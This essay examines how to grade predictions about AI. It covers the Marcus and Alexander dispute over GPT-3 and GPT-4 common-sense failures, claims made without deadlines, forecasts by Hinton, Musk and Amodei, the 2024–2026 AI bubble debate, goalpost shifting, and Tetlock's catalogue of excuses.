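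But the comparison by Davis and Marcus is also weak. With samples this small, the margin of error on their five-point difference is about 13 points either way, so their results are compatible with anything from a modest decline to a large improvement. They also took their questions from the list they had told others not to use for measuring progress. Both sides graded the answers themselves, knowing which model had produced them. Alexander gave half credit to an answer in which a lawyer wears a bathing suit to court. Davis and Marcus failed a very similar one, partly because it added that a court might allow this in hot weather.

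The result for GPT-4 was much clearer. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), a LessWrong post, reports that its author gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts Alexander had quoted and judged every answer correct. Luck can't plausibly explain this, because a model with a 45% chance on each prompt would almost never pass all 15. Contamination might explain some of it, although the author reworded a couple of the prompts and GPT-4 did just as well. The post's summary describes the 15 as failures of GPT-3, but nine were failures of GPT-2, and Alexander had already found that a newer GPT-3 could handle most of those. The test also left out the rest of the 2020 list, including everything GPT-3 had got right.

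### A prompt and a kind of failure

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus replied to Alexander that re-running old prompts was beside the point, because what mattered was whether the general phenomena could be replicated, not "the specific strings" he and Davis had tested. He accepted that the chance of a right answer to any given question had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He listed six kinds of trouble from the 2020 article: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and individuals, and non sequiturs. He thought none of them had gone away, because the systems still had no cognitive models of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4, assuming it was basically the same architecture with more data.

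In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander turned down the bet because he also expected GPT-4 to make many mistakes. He had claimed that the next model would fix particular mistakes, and he doubted that Marcus wanted to dispute that. Their real disagreement was about whether the mistakes would eventually run out. Since they hardly disagreed about how GPT-4 would behave, its answers are a poor basis for declaring either of them the winner.

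Marcus's distinction is reasonable. Someone who memorises the answer to one algebra problem hasn't learned algebra, and a model that gets the cranberry question right may still have little idea what is safe to drink. But he didn't say how anyone could tell that a kind of failure had gone. He wrote "If that ever changes, I can retire" about the models' weakness at understanding the world, but he didn't specify what result would show that it had changed.

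The bet Marcus offered doesn't supply such a test. Suppose two people can try 500 prompts in a day. They will find about 200 failures if the model gets 40% wrong, and about five if it gets 1% wrong. Either number is enough to fill an article, though the two models are very different. Marcus also allowed that breaking GPT-4 might take three paragraphs of prompt instead of one. If a kind of failure counts as persisting whenever a prompt of any length can produce it, it will probably persist forever, and it persists in people too. Alexander gave a five-year-old the same questions, and she got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. He asked whether her mistakes meant she had no model of the world.

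It would be better to compare models' error rates with those of ten-year-olds, as both sides had more or less suggested. Alexander gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model built with deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. For example, he said, it might beat a ten-year-old. In early 2023, Marcus and Davis published rules for testing language models in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. One rule was to avoid trick questions that would fool a ten-year-old. We could therefore say that failures of physical reasoning persist in a model if it gets more new questions about everyday physics wrong than ten-year-olds do, which is a test either side could lose.

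### Finding new questions

The questions for such a test have to come from people who aren't looking for failures, and most of the published questions didn't. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, described his results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He left out about ten runs of one story in which GPT-3 had answered correctly. The article in Communications of the ACM included a request for readers to send interesting failures to an online collection. Such a collection can help show what goes wrong, but it can't provide an error rate because it leaves out the successes.

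New problems at least reduce the chance that a model has seen the answers. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) tested GPT-4 on 21 reasoning problems, most of them written from scratch and the rest altered to make them harder to recognise. GPT-4's mistakes on these problems are stronger evidence that the kinds of failure persisted than its 15 right answers are that they had disappeared. But one person chose the problems and analysed the answers qualitatively, so the results can't show how GPT-4 would do on a typical problem.

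Another option is to borrow questions written for a different purpose. xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) begins with an anecdote much like those of Marcus and Davis, whose 2020 list included several questions about soup and missing spoons. Asked whether someone with only a fork could eat their soup, GPT-4 suggested scooping it up with the fork, or wrapping foil around the prongs to make a spoon. The blogger called these ideas absurd, but a reader commented that they would help a bit if nothing else worked, so whether the answer counts as a failure depends on who is judging.

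The blogger then turned to 1,000 questions from an existing database, each asking which of three objects is least like the other two. Large numbers of people had already answered them, and nobody had selected them based on GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 33%, and a perfect predictor of the majority about 92%. Given an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder, GPT-4 picked the anchor, while people picked the banana peel. The sample is fair, but it tests whether GPT-4 groups objects the way people do, not whether it knows things like what happens to soup on a fork.

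To test Marcus's six kinds, someone would have to commission new questions. Several writers could work from a description of each kind and a few samples, without access to any model. A group of ten-year-olds would answer the questions, and the organisers would drop any that most of the children got wrong, run all the rest on the model, and publish every result. Each model would have to answer roughly 1,600 separate questions, about 20 times as many as Davis and Marcus used, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two models like those of 2020 and 2022.

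*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* asked Marcus for prompts that would make GPT-4 look dumb and mostly still work against GPT-5. A reader of the post similarly argued that if some class of problems really will stay hard, someone should be able to build a benchmark that models keep failing. This is a good challenge because the critic has to commit before the next model exists, but it may ask for more than Marcus ever claimed to know. When OpenAI released GPT-4 without describing its training data, Marcus complained that this left no way to anticipate which problems it would solve. If he is right, we can use his list of kinds of failure to predict that the next model will fail somewhere, but not where.

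Some kinds of failure can also diminish while others persist. In *Don't Ride This Bike!* (2024), Marcus and Davis reported that by October 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was drawing fewer people with six fingers and mixing up the relations between objects less often, but could almost never follow instructions about the parts of an object. A single verdict on whether "the failures" persisted would hide this difference. Davis has also kept some of his test lists fixed, which guards against choosing questions to suit the result. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), he gave a newer system 17 old image prompts and allowed three attempts at each, as he had in November 2024.

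### Old failures cited against new models

Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that a description can be true when written but mislead people who repeat it later. He thought researchers who wanted to counter hype had started to understate what the best systems could do. One of his main examples was a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Bowman accepted the experiment but objected that other researchers kept citing it as evidence about current technology after newer models had become much harder to distract. He worried that this would make researchers less credible when they warned about real harms, and would leave people unprepared for more capable systems.

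In the 2023 survey *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman wrote that brief interactions with a model are often misleading, since a model that fails at a task may succeed when someone rewords the request. But the same year, Marcus and Davis wrote in Communications of the ACM that when a new model passes a published question, a slight rewording or a slightly different example will often bring the failure back. These warnings are compatible, and together they give critics a reason to test the current model before repeating an old finding and proponents a reason to try new questions before declaring the finding obsolete.

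By 2025 the gap between an outdated model and a current one could be a few months. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, Todd (2025) complained that Marcus was criticising limitations OpenAI had already overcome. (Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that takes rapid AI progress seriously.) Marcus had asked ChatGPT for a table of the US states with their populations, areas and incomes, and it had left some states out. Todd said Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o. When Todd gave the same request to o1, a newer reasoning model, it listed all 50 states and handled the follow-up questions he tried.

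Marcus's example was a fair description of a product that many people were using, but Todd was right that it was out of date as evidence of what language models in general could do that month. Todd's test had the same weakness as Alexander's, because he re-ran only the published failures and so could find only improvement. He also argued that o1 was still fundamentally a language model "just with a bunch of extra reinforcement learning", and that scaling clearly hadn't run out. Whether o1 supports that conclusion depends on whether the extra training counts as scaling. One reader objected to Todd's combative tone, adding that Marcus is willing to admit mistakes when people point them out without attacking him, but this objection doesn't address Todd's evidence.

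### Grading the conclusion of 2020

Marcus's conclusion about GPT-2 gets a different grade depending on whether we treat it as a description, a weak forecast or a strong one.

Read as a description, Marcus's claim is roughly "In January 2020, GPT-2 could not reliably answer simple questions about quantities, places and causes." This was true. His examples and pilot benchmark support it, and GPT-4's 15 right answers don't affect it. But he wrote more broadly of "current systems", and a test of GPT-2 is weaker evidence about those. His remark that they have no real sense of time or place is partly a claim about understanding, which right and wrong answers alone can't settle.

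A weak forecast would be "The next, larger model of this type will still make mistakes of these kinds." GPT-3's mistakes had confirmed this by August 2020. It doesn't matter how Marcus and Davis chose their questions, because one clear mistake of each kind is enough. The same forecast about GPT-4 also looks right, given the soup and the 21 problems. But it wouldn't give Marcus a better score than Alexander, who also expected GPT-4 to make such mistakes. If both had put the chance at 95%, both would have received a Brier score of 0.0025.

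The strong forecast is "No model of this type, however large, will answer such questions reliably, so progress requires a different approach." If "such questions" means the printed prompts, GPT-4 had refuted it by March 2023, at least for the nine that Alexander quoted. If it means new questions of the same kinds, scoring the forecast requires something like the test against ten-year-olds and a decision about what "this type" covers. OpenAI trained o1 with a lot of reinforcement learning, which it hadn't used for the version of GPT-2 that Marcus tested. If a "different approach" means the hybrid that Marcus described in February 2020, o1 isn't one, and its successes count against the forecast. If any substantial change in training qualifies, almost no successful model could count against the forecast.

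It would be unfair to date the strong forecast to January 2020, because Marcus wrote "so far" then and recommended only that people *consider* investing elsewhere. By June 2022 he was making a much stronger claim, that large language models are "inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world" unless combined with symbolic systems (programs that work with explicit facts and rules). That claim belongs on his record under the later date, as a strong forecast with no deadline.

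In the same reply he wrote that he would be "very surprised" if GPT-4 didn't share the unreliability he saw in earlier models. This counts as a hit, and if "very surprised" meant a 10% chance of being wrong, his Brier score is 0.01. The bet he offered alongside it is harder to grade because he assumed that GPT-4 would have basically the same architecture as GPT-3, and OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's architecture when it released the model.

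## Claims without a deadline

In 2022, Marcus said that language models were inherently weak at understanding the world, but he gave no date for judging the claim. Many claims by both skeptics and proponents lack a deadline. A single success would refute "AI will never do X" or confirm "AI will do X", but without a deadline, no amount of waiting can confirm the first or refute the second.

Both speakers can therefore go decades without being proved wrong. As long as X hasn't happened, the one who said "never" can count each passing year as confirmation, and the one who said "eventually" can call it a delay. Only X happening would settle the dispute, and it would prove "eventually" right. That means only the proponent can be proved right about what AI will be able to do, but only the skeptic can be proved right about a financial crash, since there the skeptic is the one who says "eventually".

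Luu found both forms while checking Zitron's record. He didn't score Zitron's statement that progress towards AGI will never happen, because nobody could ever reliably mark it as right. He also left out a prediction that a company would have to add subscriptions, because Zitron could always say it would happen later.

The claim that X will never happen gains support as time passes without X, and how much depends on how soon the other side expected it. Suppose proponents give X a 90% chance of happening within ten years, and ten years pass without it. That outcome had a 10% chance on their view and a 100% chance on the "never" view, so the odds in favour of "never" should rise tenfold. If the proponents had said 20%, the odds should rise only by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. A "never" claim therefore gains much support only if its opponents confidently predicted X by a particular date.

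### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, mocked the prediction in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He noted that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one well-known program, and that no program could play even amateur chess with two years left before Simon's deadline.

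In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt and colleagues at MIT. AI researchers were delighted, and many treated the game as the refutation of a prediction. Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, replied that he hadn't made one. He had described the programs of 1965 and had never said they would stay that bad.

Dreyfus's wording supports him, because his sentence about amateur chess is in the present tense and fairly described the programs he knew about. But he also offered a theory of why programs played badly. He argued that good human players "zero in" on a promising part of the board before they start counting out moves, and that programs could only count out. Readers could reasonably infer that programs of this kind would never become really strong. Dreyfus didn't say how strong they could get or by when, so he could deny having predicted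 anything, and his critics could say that he obviously had.

If we turn the theory into a forecast that no program relying mainly on counting out moves would beat the best human players, it failed in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Simon's forecast had failed 30 years earlier. He was right that a computer would beat the champion, but he had given a date, so everyone could see by the end of 1967 that he had been much too optimistic. Nobody could have said then whether the claim about counting out moves was right, because it had no deadline.

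### "Hitting a wall"

Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, is more cautious than its title. It suggests that deep learning may already be running into the limits of scaling and is perhaps close to diminishing returns, and it points to truthfulness, reasoning and common sense as areas where bigger models had begun to falter. It doesn't say how long the wall would last or how much improvement would show that there wasn't one.

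A year later, GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3 on exams and on Marcus's published questions. The essay was wrong if it meant that the next large model would barely improve at reasoning. But if it meant that making models bigger would *at some point* stop helping, no results from GPT-4 or any later model could refute it.

Marcus was still citing the essay more than three years later. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. Marcus told Fortune (2025) that this shouldn't have surprised anyone, since he had said in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. But he also called GPT-5 "not a terrible model" and complained that it wasn't the leap people had been led to expect. That complaint compares GPT-5 with OpenAI's promises. To support a claim about a wall, he would have to compare the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and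 say in advance how much smaller the later improvement had to be.

Zitron openly gave up dates, and Luu quotes him as writing that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by an earlier dated prediction. He thought it more useful to spell out what would happen when the AI bubble popped. That would be an improvement, but without a date the claim still can't be graded. Luu finds that Zitron made fewer dated statements afterwards and wonders whether his earlier misses were the reason. That's plausible, but a forecaster who had honestly concluded that timing is unpredictable would do the same.

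### When proponents give dates

Proponents who give dates take a risk that Dreyfus and Zitron avoided, and several well-known proponents have missed their deadlines. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists six examples, including forecasts by Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei. It includes only misses, so it can't be used to estimate how often proponents are wrong, but it shows how much people can argue about a claim even when it has a date.

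Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He immediately added that it might take ten. Keenable's list quotes him without this hedge, as Marcus did at the start of his essay about the wall. With the hedge, the forecast ran until the autumn of 2026.

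The usual refutation also addresses a different claim from the one Hinton made. Keenable's evidence for the miss is a 2025 remark that AI hadn't replaced a single radiologist, but Hinton forecast that AI would *do better* than radiologists. Hospitals might keep radiologists even if AI outperformed them, for legal reasons or because radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors. To grade the forecast, a judge would have to compare the error rates of AI systems and radiologists, and the result could differ between one type of scan and a radiologist's whole workload. Hinton's advice, which was based on the assumption that radiologists would soon have too little work, is easier to grade. Someone who followed it in 2016 would have given up a career that was still in demand nine years later. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis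 of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Musk's dates are much closer together. In 2019 he said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". In March 2024 he said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year. He also promised that a robotaxi service would start in Austin on 22 June 2025 with nobody in the car. According to Keenable, the service started that day with safety drivers. The Austin promise is easy to grade because it specified a place, a day and a condition that any passenger could check, and it failed. The claim about intelligence is harder to grade because there's no agreed way to measure whether an AI is smarter than every person.

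Unless a scorer keeps all the old dates, someone who keeps replacing a missed date with a new one is effectively making an undated claim. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance every January that a technology will arrive that year, and it arrives in the fifth year. The forecaster can then truthfully say "I said it was coming," but their average Brier score is (4 × 0.81 + 0.01)/5 = 0.65, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Someone who said 20% every year would have averaged 0.16.

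People disagree mostly about what Amodei's forecast covered, not about its date. On 10 March 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. That period ended in September. Keenable counts the forecast as a miss because the highest public figures for major technology companies were between 25% and 30%, though it also marks the measure as ambiguous. Amodei said in October that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it works with.

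He had said in March that "we're not far from the world" in which AI writes that much code, and he was talking about what would happen to programmers' jobs. Both the wording and the subject suggest he meant programming in general, and on that reading he was wrong by a wide margin. On the narrow reading he may have been right or nearly right, but the evidence would have to come from the company he runs. Whether he was right would also depend on whether "the code" includes throwaway scripts or only what ends up in finished products, since AI probably writes a larger share of the scripts. A judge could accept the narrow reading as a separate claim, but it would be much less impressive, because a company that builds coding models is one of the first places you would expect AI to write most of the code.

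### The AI bubble

A bubble is a period in which prices are far above what future profits would justify. Marcus has warned about one in generative AI since August 2023, but he has not always given a date.

In spring 2024, Marcus (2024) wrote that without a huge advance by the end of the year, the generative AI bubble "may start to pop by this time next year". A few months later, Marcus (2024) thought it was already bursting and gave its dates as "November, 2022 - July 2024, RIP". In early August, in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, Marcus (2024) regretted having just told WIRED that the collapse would come in 2025. He now wrote that it was "days or weeks" away and likely to come before the end of 2024.

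Two days later, US shares had their worst day in about two years, and a commentary in Fortune (2024) described a growing sense that the bubble had begun to deflate. Someone scoring at that point might have judged Marcus's prediction correct. But shares soon recovered, and in October investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion.

Marcus kept changing how specific his predictions were. In *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?*, written after GPT-5 came out, he said he didn't know what would happen next, because share prices depend on unpredictable crowd psychology. In a later post, he thought 2026 would likely be the year everything fell apart. In *Two ways it might all fall apart*, published on 24 August 2026, he expected a collapse "sooner or later. Maybe not today, but eventually".

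The market fell sharply that November. On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, dropped 5.5%. Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout* reports that this left it more than 10% below its record of 6 October, and that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost over $440 billion in value in one day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the following week. An AFP report in The Standard, *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026), says the index fell another 5.28% on 20 November, erasing its gains for the year. The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) reports that the narrower Nasdaq-100 was about 20% below its peak at its lowest point.

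The market quickly recovered part of its loss. Nvidia reinstated Huang, the Nasdaq Composite rose 6.5% in a day, and by 1 December it was up about 6% for the year, according to ABC News' *'Gut check'* (2026). Three days later, the Nasdaq-100 fell 2.6%, partly because of a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue goals.

Marcus wrote on 5 November that the bubble "may finally have popped". By 16 November, in *Game over, man?*, he was more confident: "Sure looks like the bubble has finally popped". Other observers disagreed about whether "popped" was the right word. An analyst told AFP that the bubble had already deflated, while an economist quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data* thought it was deflating rather than bursting. Jared Bernstein's *AI Bubble Update* discusses a Wall Street Journal columnist's suggestion that only a "mini-bubble" in data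 centres and chips had burst. Chip companies' shares had doubled and then fallen 43%, but Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, which don't rely on AI for most of their income, had held up.

Whether the bubble has popped depends a lot on the threshold. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter proposed counting it as popped when Nvidia's shares reached about $50. They closed at $181.60 on 5 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*, so they would have had to lose another 72%. Marcus's own description from August 2024 gives mixed results. He said that many people might lose their shirts, and some investors in chip companies presumably did. He also said that investors might stop handing over money at the same rate, yet Anthropic raised $91 billion when it went public in the middle of the fall.

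A scorer should grade Marcus's statements separately. The forecast that the bubble would likely collapse by the end of 2024 failed, and a crash in 2026 wouldn't change that. If "likely" meant 70%, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49. The score for the 2026 forecast depends on what counts as falling apart, and the year wasn't over when he declared the bubble popped. The claim that used "eventually" couldn't have failed on any date. The November posts describe the market, and a judge can check them once there's an agreed threshold.

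The press mostly blamed the fall on midterms in which Democrats critical of data centres did well, the trouble at Nvidia, inflation, and doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. Marcus had been raising those doubts for three years, so he deserves some credit for that part of the explanation. He admitted that he had not foreseen the events at Nvidia, writing in a post that month that "None of this was on my bingo card".

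Gary Gensler, former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made a bubble forecast that is easier to grade. Tom's Guide's *Gary Gensler warns the AI bubble is likely to burst* reports that he expects prices to fall and the economy to soften before November 2028. "Soften" needs a definition, but he will have been wrong if the economy keeps growing strongly until then.

### One claim graded at three horizons

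If an author won't give a date for a claim, a scorer can still check it at several dates. For example, a critic might say that shares in AI companies "will crash", where everyone agrees that a crash means a fall of at least half from the peak. If pressed, the critic might give a 70% chance of a crash within two years, 85% within five and 95% within ten.

For comparison, a forecaster who knows nothing about AI might assume that shares like these have a 10% chance of crashing in any given year. The chance of at least one crash in *n* years is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 19%, 41% and 65% over the same periods of two, five and ten years. In this example, the shares crash in the fourth year.

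| Horizon | Crash by then? | Critic's forecast | Critic's Brier score | Comparison forecast | Comparison Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | No | 70% | 0.49 | 19% | 0.04 |
| 5 years | Yes | 85% | 0.02 | 41% | 0.35 |
| 10 years | Yes | 95% | 0.00 | 65% | 0.12 |

The critic is well behind after two years and well ahead after five. At ten years the critic is still ahead, but by less, because a crash within ten years was likely anyway. The critic was right to think a crash more likely than usual but too confident that it would come soon. In this example the two effects cancel out, and both average 0.17 over the three horizons.

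The result depends on when the crash comes. A crash in the first year would have given the critic an average of 0.04 and the comparison forecaster 0.38, while a crash in the eighth would have given them 0.41 and 0.11. The three rows also overlap, since a crash within five years is also a crash within ten, so good scores on two rows aren't separate successes.

If the critic had said only "it will crash", the verdict would have been "not yet" after two years and "right" from the fourth year on, regardless of the comparison forecaster's score. Anyone who chooses the time horizon after the result is known can decide who wins, so the scorer has to choose the horizons beforehand.

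The two-year check on Marcus's original warning was due in August 2025, when there had been no lasting crash, and the five-year check is due in August 2028. The comparison forecast matters even more for real markets, because moderate drops are common. In 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2025, the Nasdaq Composite dropped more than 20% from a peak. If a 20% drop is enough to confirm a warning, a warning issued at random will usually be confirmed within a few years.

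### "Early, not wrong"

People whose predictions come true late, or haven't come true yet, often say that they were early, not wrong. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about direction. Simon was right that computers would beat the best chess players, although it happened 30 years later than he predicted. He should get credit for that, but his prediction that it would happen by 1967 should be scored as a miss.

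How much an error in timing matters depends on what people could have used the prediction for. Hinton's forecast was a reason to stop training radiologists *now*, so being a decade early would defeat most of its purpose. Timing matters just as much to investors. Marcus told Fortune that he thinks every day of a line attributed to the economist John Maynard Keynes, that markets can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent.

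One way to test an early warning about a bubble is to check whether prices later fell below their level on the day of the warning. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in the markets. The Nasdaq Composite rose from about 1,300 at the time to above 5,000 in March 2000, then fell to about 1,100 in October 2002. Greenspan was more than three years early, but someone who waited could eventually have bought those shares for less than they cost when he spoke.

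Marcus's August 2024 warning hadn't passed this test by late November 2026. The Nasdaq-100 was at about 18,400 just before he published it and closed near 26,000 on 25 November 2026, about 40% higher even after most of the fall. The test is crude, because his warning was mainly about generative AI companies and the index includes many others. The warning could still pass if prices keep falling.

Saying that a prediction was early is a weaker defence when the speaker would never give it up. Luu compares Zitron with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India did, and Ehrlich conceded that he had got some things wrong. Yet in 2015 he said of the same book that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today". If a prediction can still be called early after nearly 50 years, it's hard to see what would count as wrong.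 Kurzweil and other futurists have used the same defence for optimistic forecasts, and Luu notes that some of their predictions came true but took two to twenty times longer than they had said.

Some predictions can't be defended as "early". Luu quotes a friend who was surprised at how many people say Zitron is "just early" when defending his claims that models had stopped improving. A forecast of a crash can come true late. But if someone said in 2024 that models wouldn't improve over the next two years, and they did, a plateau in 2030 wouldn't make that statement true.

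## Changing a claim after the result is known

Someone who says "I was early" changes the date of a claim, but people also change the claim itself. This is goalpost shifting when they change what would count against the claim after the result is known, without recording the original claim as failed. Suppose a critic says in 2022 that no language model will pass the bar exam, because passing takes real legal reasoning. A model passes in 2023, and the critic replies that the exam mostly tests memory and that the real test is representing a client. The critic may be right about the exam, but this is goalpost shifting unless the critic admits that the forecast failed. A critic who admits it and then predicts that no model will represent clients competently by 2028 has learned from the result.

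Four questions help to separate the two:

1. Did the speaker say that meeting the old standard would be enough, or only that failing it was a symptom of something missing?
2. Did the speaker announce the new standard before the result?
3. Could the new claim fail too?
4. Did the speaker record the old claim as lost?

The claim may not have changed at all if the old standard was only an indirect sign of what was being claimed, or if the speaker announced the new standard before the result was known. If the claim did change, the change is fair as long as the speaker records that the old claim failed and the new one could also turn out to be wrong.

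A critic who cites a model's silly answer as a sign that it lacks common sense hasn't said that a model with sensible answers must have it. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this explicit in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, before GPT-4 came out. He doubted that larger models would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had published, but added that avoiding them wouldn't show that the models were approaching AGI. When GPT-4 got the published questions right, his doubt looked wrong, but he could repeat his second claim unchanged.

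Still, when a symptom goes away, that is evidence against the critic's claim. Suppose a model with common sense would answer a given question correctly 95% of the time, and a model without it 40% of the time. One right answer favours common sense by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4 to 1, and five right answers to unrelated questions favour it by about 76 to 1. A critic who cites failures as symptoms should become much less confident as they disappear, even though no single success refutes the claim.

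### Revisions that take a risk

The idea that a revised claim should risk a new failure comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who developed it around 1970. He pointed out that scientists rarely give up a theory over one bad result. They keep its central ideas and change a supporting assumption, which he thought was often reasonable. He called a research program progressive if its changes led to new predictions, at least some of which came true. In a degenerating program, changes only accommodate results that are already known.

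*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay about when critics of AI may raise their standards, explains the distinction with two cases from astronomy. Uranus didn't follow the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle looked through his telescope and found Neptune there. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth, by contrast, explained the planets' odd movements with epicycles, small circles that a planet follows while it travels around a bigger one. According to the essay, they kept adding epicycles to fit known movements and never predicted anything new. (Historians doubt that they piled up epicycles quite like this, but the distinction doesn't depend on it.)

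A revised claim can make a testable prediction that turns out wrong. Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, which he named Vulcan. Nobody could find it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit without it. Le Verrier's second proposal was as legitimate as his first because astronomers could test it by looking for the planet.

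*Summits and Goalposts* approves of François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, for stating with each new version which further abilities that version is meant to test. It criticizes commentators who explain after each success why it doesn't count but never say what would.

### Solved tasks that stop counting

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing listed things that people said a machine would never do, such as have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. He thought people were mostly generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and had narrow purposes. He also noticed that explaining how a machine could do one of these things didn't impress anyone, because they considered the method "really rather base".

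The AI effect is the tendency to stop regarding something as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think* (1979), where critics respond to each new success by saying that it isn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made the same point around 1970. Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) popularized his remark as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler later said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's version could describe a harmless change in what people call AI, since engineers stopped using the term for things like reading printed text once these worked well. In the original version, Tesler accuses people of changing their idea of intelligence.

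The best defence of skeptics who changed a claim after the result was known is that they sometimes had good reason to. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post from the year of GPT-4's release, argues that people could find out what a goal had left out only by reaching it. When only people could play chess, it was natural to assume that a chess computer would have to think, since people are generally intelligent. Good chess programs turned out to do little besides search through possible moves, which made it clear that chess had been a poor proxy for general intelligence. The post compares this to driverless cars. Few people working on them in 2007 would have listed pranksters who put traffic cones on the hood as a problem to solve.

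Proponents had made the same mistake about chess. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Hofstadter guessed in his 1979 book that only a generally intelligent program would beat everyone at chess. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. His revision is a good model because he said both what he had believed and that it was wrong.

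Deep Blue's designers published how it worked, and it couldn't do anything but play chess, so there is evidence besides its victory that chess was a poor proxy for intelligence. *The AI Progress Paradox* extends the argument to a biology exam for American high-school students, on which GPT-4 did well. It says that almost anyone would have expected the exam to take substantial reasoning, and concludes that shallow reasoning with a huge store of knowledge must be enough. This is less convincing, because the post doesn't show that GPT-4's reasoning was shallow, and GPT-4 could do many things besides biology. If a machine's success is the only evidence that a task was a poor proxy, the same defence can be used for every task a machine succeeds at.

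### Seven excuses

Tetlock's experts had little room to change their claims afterwards. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that they rated three possible outcomes for each question, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, on a scale from 0 to 10. Tetlock's 2005 book sorts their excuses for failed forecasts into seven kinds. The AI examples below are partly real and partly hypothetical.

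| Excuse | Example from AI |
|---|---|
| The conditions I assumed weren't met | If GPT-4 had turned out reliable, Marcus could have said that it didn't have the architecture his bet assumed. |
| An outside shock got in the way | Someone who expected AI shares to rise through 2026 could blame the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. |
| It nearly happened | Someone who predicted a crash in August 2024 could point to the worst day for US shares in about two years. |
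| It will happen later | Hinton said he had been wrong about the timing of AI in radiology but not the direction. |
| The subject is too unpredictable | Marcus, who had earlier predicted a collapse within weeks, wrote in 2025 that share prices depend on unpredictable crowd psychology. |
| It was the better mistake to make | OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. It later reported no strong evidence of misuse, and a defender could say that too much caution beats too little. |
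| Something unlikely happened | In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave about an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did, and he could say that 8% events do happen. |

Any of these excuses can be true. Hinton may well be right about the direction, and one event he gave an 8% chance proves little about Christiano, though his Brier score of 0.85 still goes into his average. People show bias when they accept an excuse only when it favors their side. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) studied how experts on world politics reacted to claims that history had nearly gone differently. They tended to reject claims that threatened their view of the past and accept those that rescued a failed forecast. This tendency was strongest among experts who preferred simple, settled answers.

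The trouble at Nvidia was partly to blame for the fall of November 2026, so anyone who says that the bubble nearly burst in August 2024 should also consider whether the 2026 fall nearly didn't happen.
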